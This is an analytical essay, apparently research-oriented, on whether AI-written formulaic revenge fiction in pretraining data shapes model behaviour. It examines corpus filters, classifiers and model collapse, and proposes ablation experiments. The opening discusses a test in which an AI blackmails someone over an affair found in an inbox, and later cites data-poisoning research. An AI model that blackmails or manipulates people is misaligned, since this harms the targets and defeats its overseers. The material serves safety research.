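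The blackmail test resembles a farm story rather closely. The protagonist finds incriminating messages about an affair shortly before being wronged. In farm fiction, whoever holds such a secret uses it, and the reader is meant to approve. The stories thus justify the action as well as show it, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that training examples are more effective when they include reasons. A model that learned this convention from stories about wives who discover a second phone might apply it to an AI that finds evidence of an affair in an inbox.

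However, affairs and blackmail are just as common in crime novels and soap operas, so a model trained without farm stories would still see the same plots. To have its own effect, farm fiction would have to add something specific, perhaps the idea that a faultless victim is entitled to revenge. No one has tested whether models learn that from it.

The setting of a farm story should also limit what it teaches about an assistant. A revenge tale on a website full of them is good evidence of how such pages continue, but poor evidence of how an AI treats someone who wants help with a tax return. The insecure code had no broader effect on models when the request gave a reason for it, and a familiar genre may explain a narrator's scheming in much the same way.

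Tice and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their bad examples showed AI systems facing dilemmas from the test. When spread throughout training, these examples raised the base model's misaligned choices by only six points on matching dilemmas and not at all on held-out ones. Stories without AI should affect such choices less. They might have more effect on conduct this test did not measure, such as appeals to guilt.

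Post-training covers ordinary chats thoroughly, so the case against transfer is stronger there. Transfer is more plausible when a model works alone for a long time and encounters something like a plot, such as a betrayal, a secret or a deadline. Safety training has covered such situations less well, and the blackmail also appeared in them.

### How the amounts compare

The documents that Tice and colleagues added made up about 1% of the training text, five times the rough estimate of 0.2% for all AI-written literature. If farm stories made up that entire 0.2%, worked as well as purpose-written bad examples, and had an effect proportional to their amount, the six-point rise in the base model would shrink to about one point, which is no larger than the margin of error.

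The bad examples added late in training made up only 0.1% of all the text, but they left the finished models about ten points worse than the unfiltered one. The overall share can mislead because these examples were far more concentrated within their own stages, at about 1% of midtraining or half of the extra billion tokens. Farm fiction is unlikely to reach such concentrations late in training if developers carefully select the text for those stages. The risk is higher if a developer finishes training on a fresh, lightly filtered crawl.

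The total amount of farm fiction could also exceed any of these doses. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.2% is 20 billion tokens, nearly four times what Tice and colleagues added. They cite research on poisoning attacks, in which someone plants harmful documents in training data. It found that an attack needs nearly the same number of documents however large the corpus is. It is unknown whether the same holds for a model's values, because a poisoning attack repeats one narrow pattern, while farm stories compete with every other story in the corpus.

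Researchers could test farm fiction at the late dose cheaply, because Tice and colleagues have released their models and data. They could take the unfiltered base model and repeat the final billion tokens, replacing the bad examples with 500 million tokens of farm stories. A second model would get the same amount of ordinary short fiction. Based on the original runs, the extra training and the worked examples would take about 200 hours of processor time per model, or roughly $350, before preference tuning. If this concentrated dose did not change the finished model's behavior, farm stories spread more thinly through pretraining would be a much less likely cause of concern.

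## What filters remove and what follows

A developer who worries about farm fiction could try to filter it out of the training corpus. Developers already filter web pages heavily, and three teams have openly documented how they do it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built FineWeb. A large group of universities and companies built DCLM, a testbed for comparing training corpora. The Allen Institute for AI built the corpus for OLMo 3. All three teams wanted to remove gibberish, spam and repetition. The wedding story is none of these if a language model wrote it from scratch for one website, in 500 words of clean English.

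### One story, step by step

FineWeb and OLMo 3 both start filtering with a list of web addresses to reject. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes using a list of adult sites, and OLMo 3's list also covers spam. A farm's domain would be on such a list only if somebody had reported it, but a developer could add domains that fact-checkers have identified.

The next rules reject pages with too little text, too many symbols, too few common English words or heavily repeated lines. The rules from Dolma, the older corpus, also reject pages where too many lines end in an ellipsis. That rule might catch a slideshow that breaks off on every slide, but not a story that breaks off once. When He and colleagues applied Dolma's rules to English pages with at least 200 tokens, about 85% passed.

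These rules also remove a lot of other material, so whatever passes makes up a larger share of what remains. In *Olmo 3*, the address list, the language check and the rules together cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. If every farm story passed, farm fiction's share of the documents would be 6.5 times as large after this stage.

Deduplication would miss a newly generated story, and it might not remove repeated copies of the same story either. When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, they first deduplicated across all 96 crawls, which removed up to 90% of the text from the oldest ones. In a test on one old crawl, a model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the text that remained. They therefore deduplicated each crawl separately, so a farm story that stays online for years can appear in FineWeb once for every crawl that collected it.

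OLMo 3 removed exact copies across all crawls and cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one copy of each. This would remove most copies of a long notice saying that real events inspired the story, so researchers could no longer use the notice to find farm pages in the finished corpus.

Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning, so it has a better chance of catching two stories with the same plot. Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) tested it while building DCLM. The resulting model scored 27.1 on a set of benchmarks, slightly below the 27.5 scored without this step, and they left it out.

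Toxicity filters would probably let the story through as well. *Dolma* (2024) describes a content filter that runs after the quality rules, and C4, an older corpus, excluded any page with even one word from a list of "bad words". Farm stories are full of cruelty but contain few obscenities, partly because advertisers avoid pages that have them.

### What the quality classifiers look for

So far, no step has treated the wedding story differently from an honest blog post. A quality classifier might. DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a simple and very fast method. In effect, it learns a weight *w* for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, and scores a document with *n* such items as

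1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *b* + (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*) / *n*

and *b* is a constant. Only the average weight matters. Moving the wedding story's reversal from the last paragraph to the first would ruin it as bait but would barely change its score.

The weights come from about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages. The other half are examples of good text, taken from highly rated posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the good examples as mostly GPT-4 conversations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that they are not encyclopaedic or book-style prose.

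DCLM keeps the highest-scoring 10% of documents. Li, Fang and colleagues chose these good examples because they led to better benchmark results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia and 37.5 when they came from Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit.

DCLM's filter therefore selects web pages partly for their resemblance to a language model's answers. At first this affected few AI-written pages, because DCLM's collection stops before 2023. OLMo 3's crawls run to the end of 2024, and its developers added two sets of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, to the examples of good text. WildChat's users often ask for stories, so these examples probably include some stories that ChatGPT wrote.

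A high score can also get a page repeated in the corpus. OLMo 3's developers sorted the pages in each of 24 topics into 20 quality levels and repeated the highest-scoring pages. In their example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The wedding story could be dropped or appear seven times, depending largely on its vocabulary.

Penedo and colleagues also released FineWeb-Edu, which consists of 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Its classifier was trained to predict Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational a page is, so a story about a humiliated mother would presumably score low.

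Two other methods that Li, Fang and colleagues tested would probably have opposite effects on farm fiction. Keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank would exclude most farms, since few sites link to them, but this method lowered the benchmark score from 27.5 to 26.1. Perplexity filtering, which keeps text that a small language model can predict easily, raised the score from 27.5 to 29.0. AI-written text tends to be predictable, and Binoculars uses a similar measure to detect it. A perplexity filter may therefore keep the pages that an AI-text detector would remove.

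### Whether they favour machine-written text

*Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) reports that detectors built for GPT-2's output found low-quality pages better than trained spam classifiers did, and turned up traces of essay farms. The detectors worked as quality filters because text that looked machine-generated tended to be incoherent. Current models write fluently, so machine-written pages may no longer score lower on quality, and could even score higher.

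The closest published test of this seems to be on YouTube comments. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from 2018 and 2019 and had language models write others for the same videos. The study joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and ran them through typical filtering steps, including semantic deduplication. Filtering removed the least text from the human comments and from those written by several models that were each given a particular angle. It removed more from comments that a single model wrote without such guidance. A quality classifier put most of the unguided AI text in its middle tier and spread the human text more widely across tiers.

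AI-written text therefore had no clear advantage in this test. By the same logic, a farm that uses one model and one prompt should lose more stories to semantic deduplication than a farm that varies both. However, the test used comments rather than stories, and Tripto and colleagues did not report results for DCLM's classifier.

Other research gives reason to suspect that quality filters favour machine-written text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that two Llama models, asked to choose the better of two summaries, strongly favoured machine-written ones over human ones. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on a Llama model's ratings, although those ratings were for educational value. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a search model that ranked human passages far above machine-written ones after training on human text, and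 did the reverse after training on machine-written versions of the same text. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on synthetic text, so it could have acquired a similar bias, and this practice is spreading. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with a second one that was also trained partly on synthetic text.

A classifier that favors the format of chatbot answers could give stories low scores. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained like DCLM's scored many well-formed, informative pages at 0%, apparently because they were news articles or other text not written as questions and answers. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) shows that these classifiers can also respond to irrelevant features such as length.

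Researchers could measure the bias directly, without training a new language model, because DCLM's and OLMo 3's classifiers are public. They could take several thousand stories from before 2022, have a language model rewrite each one with the same plot and length, and compare the classifiers' scores for the original and the rewrite. Scoring real farm stories too would show how many each filter keeps.

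### How filters change the share of stories

Wettig and colleagues measured how two of these filters affect fiction in general. They sorted a 200-billion-token corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, then used each filter to select the 30 billion tokens with the highest scores. The table shows each category's share of the text before and after filtering. The figures in brackets, calculated from those shares, show the fraction of the category that each filter kept. Each filter kept 15% of the corpus overall.

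| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% (10% kept) | 5.4% (43% kept) |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% (11% kept) | 26.0% (17% kept) |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% (11% kept) | 3.9% (7% kept) |
| Spam and adverts | 2.2% | 0.5% (3% kept) | 1.4% (10% kept) |
| Any format, about social life | 4.8% | 1.3% (4% kept) | 4.4% (14% kept) |
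| Any format, about literature | 4.9% | 5.9% (18% kept) | 7.7% (24% kept) |

The choice of filter changes the amount of creative writing about fourfold. DCLM's filter nearly triples the share of creative writing, even though the examples of good text used to train it contain little book-style prose. One possible reason is that some of the GPT-4 answers among those examples are stories.

A farm story could fall into several of these rows. Creative writing covers short stories, chapters, poems and lyrics, but a labelling model might label a first-person story a personal blog post if it is presented as true. The wedding story belongs under social life by topic, because Wettig and colleagues told the labelling model to classify fiction by its subject. In their example, a book excerpt about a first date is about social life, not literature.

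This rule weakens the earlier estimate that 0.2% of documents are AI-written literature, because OLMo 3's developers used the same topics, and the Literature label should leave out most stories about families. Using creative writing's share instead gives 1.9% × 23.6%, or about 0.45% of the text. If DCLM's filter treated AI-written stories like any others, the figure after filtering would be 5.4% × 23.6%, or about 1.3%. Farm fiction is an unknown part of this, but a developer who uses such a filter may be training on several times as much of it as the 0.2% estimate suggests.

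The table does not show which stories survive the filters. To find out how much of each filter's benefit came from its mix of categories, Wettig and colleagues copied the mix but picked the documents within each category at random. This preserved 84% of the benchmark gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's, so DCLM's choices within categories evidently matter more. The 43% of creative writing that DCLM's filter kept might be the most literary part or the part that most resembles a chatbot's prose. Because creative writing is so varied, Johnson and colleagues concluded that developers who want a particular kind of narrative must filter within such categories.

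Developers choose filters and mixtures largely by their effect on benchmarks, few of which involve stories. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for two benchmarks, one of academic questions and one of everyday common sense. The predicted mixture cut the share of creative writing from 1.9% to 0.3% and greatly increased tutorials and academic writing. OLMo 3's developers used a similar method, which favoured science and software. These experiments show that a model can still answer questions well when most of the fiction is removed from its training data, but they didn't test how such a model writes stories.

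Filtering can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary web text. In Wettig and colleagues' tests, DCLM's filter raised the average benchmark score from 51.6% to 55.1%. But the model's perplexity on unfiltered text, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it was choosing between, rose from 12.1 to 14.0.

Filters remove some writers' work more than others'. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from websites and tested how ten filters treated pages by different kinds of people. Some quality classifiers in effect filtered by topic, and language filters overlooked English pages from some parts of the world. The study predates the OLMo 3 pipeline, but it gives developers a reason to check whose stories a new filter would discard.

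### Removing farm stories on purpose

A developer could train a classifier specifically for farm fiction. Suppose that farm fiction makes up 0.2% of documents, and that the classifier catches 80% of it and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The share of removed documents that are farm fiction is then

(0.002 × 0.8) / (0.002 × 0.8 + 0.998 × 0.01) ≈ 14%.

For every million documents, the filter removes 1,600 farm stories and 9,980 other pages, and misses 400 farm stories. Only about 14% of the removed documents are therefore farm stories. That would ruin an attempt to count farm stories, but it may be acceptable for cleaning a corpus, because the filter removes four fifths of the farm fiction and only about 1% of the other pages.

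The harm depends on which pages the classifier flags by mistake. It will rarely mistake a software manual for a farm story, but it may often make that mistake with a sincere account of a cruel mother-in-law. Suppose that 2% of the documents are honest stories and memoirs, and that the classifier wrongly flags 30% of them. Those pages account for 6,000 of the 9,980 mistakes. The overall error rate is still 1%, but the corpus has lost 30% of its honest stories and memoirs. Popular romance, fan fiction and accounts of family abuse would be especially at risk, because they share the subjects and strong feelings of farm stories.

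Judging whole sites instead of single pages would reduce false flags. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.12% of other pages, the rate that He and colleagues achieved for AI-written sites, 57% of the removed documents would be farm fiction. Raising the threshold for flagging single pages would also reduce false flags, but the classifier would miss more farm fiction. He and colleagues cite two tests of Binoculars in which lowering the rate of false flags from 5% to 1% raised the share of missed AI text, from 20% to 27% in one test and from 33% to 42% in the other.

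An AI-text detector is a poor substitute for a farm-fiction classifier. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of pages contain AI text. If so, about 96% of the flags from a detector with the same error rates as the classifier above would be correct, but it would remove almost a fifth of the corpus. Even if AI had written all the farm stories, they would make up less than 1% of the removed pages. The detector would also leave in nearly every farm story written by a person. Detectors can also flag famous human writing that language models have memorised, which is why He and colleagues' method misclassified a site that hosts the Bible. *Olmo 3* lists no AI-text detector among its filters for web pages.

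Developers also have options short of deletion. They could limit how many pages a corpus takes from any one site, which would restrict the largest farms without requiring developers to judge individual stories. They could also label each document with its source. Wettig and colleagues cite research in which such labels improved models' performance. The labels could in principle help a model associate bait with the sites that publish it, but this would need testing.

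### Model collapse

The best-known argument for removing AI-written text is that training on it can cause model collapse, which *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) describes as a progressive loss of the ability to represent improbable events. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got worse with each generation, but much less so when every training set kept a tenth of the original text.

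Rarer plots would disappear in this way. If a plot has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from *n* generated stories is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a plot with a probability of one in 1,000, the chance that it is missing from 1,000 stories is 37%. A model trained only on those stories would have no example of the plot to learn from, and neither would its successors.

The danger is much smaller if human text remains available. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed a simple regression model. Let *E* be the error after the first generation. If each generation's data replace the previous data, the error after *n* generations is *nE*, which grows without limit. If the new data join the old, the error is at most

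*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds about 1.64*E*. They found the same contrast in small language models trained on simple children's stories.

Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so a developer can reduce the risk of model collapse by combining many years of text. Using only the latest crawl is riskier, although most of its pages still contain no AI text. The risk of collapse is therefore a reason to keep old human writing in the corpus, but only a weak reason to remove farm stories in particular.

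AI-written text can still make a corpus less varied than its size suggests. In Tripto and colleagues' study, diversity fell as they added more comments for each video, and faster for model-written comments than for human ones. Developers can counter this without deleting everything a detector flags. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) trains a detector and uses its confidence scores. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* describes this approach as resampling towards more human-like text. Texts that look human then appear more often in training, and a single wrong flag does less damage.

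### When bad text helps

An experiment with toxic text provides an argument against removal. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on ordinary web text from C4. They kept the amount of C4 text the same and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, which made up between zero and a quarter of the mixture.

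The added posts made the base models more toxic, but they also made toxicity easier to locate in the models' internal activity, as a direction more clearly separated from other concepts. The researchers then shifted the activity away from that direction as the models generated text. With this correction, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, and lost less of their general ability. The best results came when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text.

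Emotional bait might work the same way. Tice and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, since bad examples slightly improved their finished model when they were spread throughout training, but not when they came only at the end.

The 4chan result may not carry over to farm stories. The extra 4chan text helped only after a correction aimed at toxicity, and without one it made the models more toxic. Developers routinely train against abusive language, but probably few train against unfair suspense or undeserved pity, which are harder to define. 4chan posts also differ sharply from ordinary web text, while a farm story may resemble other popular fiction so closely that a model forms no separate representation of it. Until someone tests this, the experiment gives reason to doubt that removal always helps, but it doesn't justify adding farm stories.

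### The missing ablation

An ablation would show whether farm fiction is worth removing. The best base corpus would be a filtered crawl from before 2023, such as DCLM's, because it contains little AI text. The researchers would remove the pages of known fiction farms from it, then train models under six conditions. In each condition, the added stories would replace an equal amount of randomly chosen web text, so every model trains on the same number of tokens.

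| Condition | Stories added | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The baseline |
| 2 | Farm stories, 0.2% of tokens | A dose close to the rough estimate |
| 3 | Farm stories, 2% | Whether the effect grows with the dose |
| 4 | Short stories by amateur writers, 2% | Whether any fiction has the same effect |
| 5 | AI-written stories without the farm formula, 2% | Whether AI authorship matters more than the formula |
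| 6 | Farm stories, 2%, followed by a farm-fiction filter | What an imperfect filter achieves and costs |

The stories in conditions 4 and 5 should match the farm stories in length and subject. The added stories should bypass the quality classifier, since it might keep more of one kind than another and change the doses.

The first round could use models with 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens. A 2% dose would be 576 million tokens, or about 860,000 stories of 500 words. If known farm sites don't supply that many, the researchers could generate the rest with prompts like those AutoBait's operators left exposed. Each condition would need at least three training runs to allow for chance differences between runs. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of their data for the same reason.

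Small models write poor stories, so the researchers should repeat each of the two most informative conditions twice, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Li, Fang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between benchmark scores at the smaller and larger sizes across ten filtering methods, but story habits may not carry over as well.

By their estimates, the 18 small runs would take 240 hours each on an H100 chip and the four large ones 3,700 hours each, or about 19,000 hours in total. At the price Tice and colleagues paid, this would come to about $33,500, slightly less than one of their models cost. Collecting the stories, post-training and testing would cost extra.

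Every model should go through the same two versions of post-training. One would use an ordinary open set of worked examples and preference pairs. The other would use the same set with every story removed, because even a few stories at this stage may strongly influence what a model writes. If farm habits survive only in the second version, ordinary post-training overrides them.

The researchers would test each model before and after post-training, using several measures:

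- **Story defaults.** The models would answer open requests, such as "Write a story", and requests close to the genre, such as a story about a mother at her son's wedding. Readers who don't know which model wrote a story would check it for the blameless narrator, the withheld secret, the public reversal and the closing moral.
- **Conduct towards users.** The researchers would count manipulative behaviour in ordinary conversations, as in the experiment on text and reward proposed earlier.
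- **Recognition.** The models would judge whether a pasted story is bait, mixed with sincere accounts of similar events. This would show whether a model without farm stories is easier to fool.
- **Costs.** Standard benchmarks would measure general ability, and perplexity on published fiction and honest memoirs would show whether the filter in condition 6 had removed something useful.

The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would justify a filter. They might require condition 3 to at least double the baseline's rate of farm plots after ordinary post-training, and condition 6 to undo most of that increase without raising perplexity on honest fiction. If even a 2% dose left the finished models' stories and conduct unchanged, a developer would have little reason to risk losing genuine fiction to remove a tenth of that amount.
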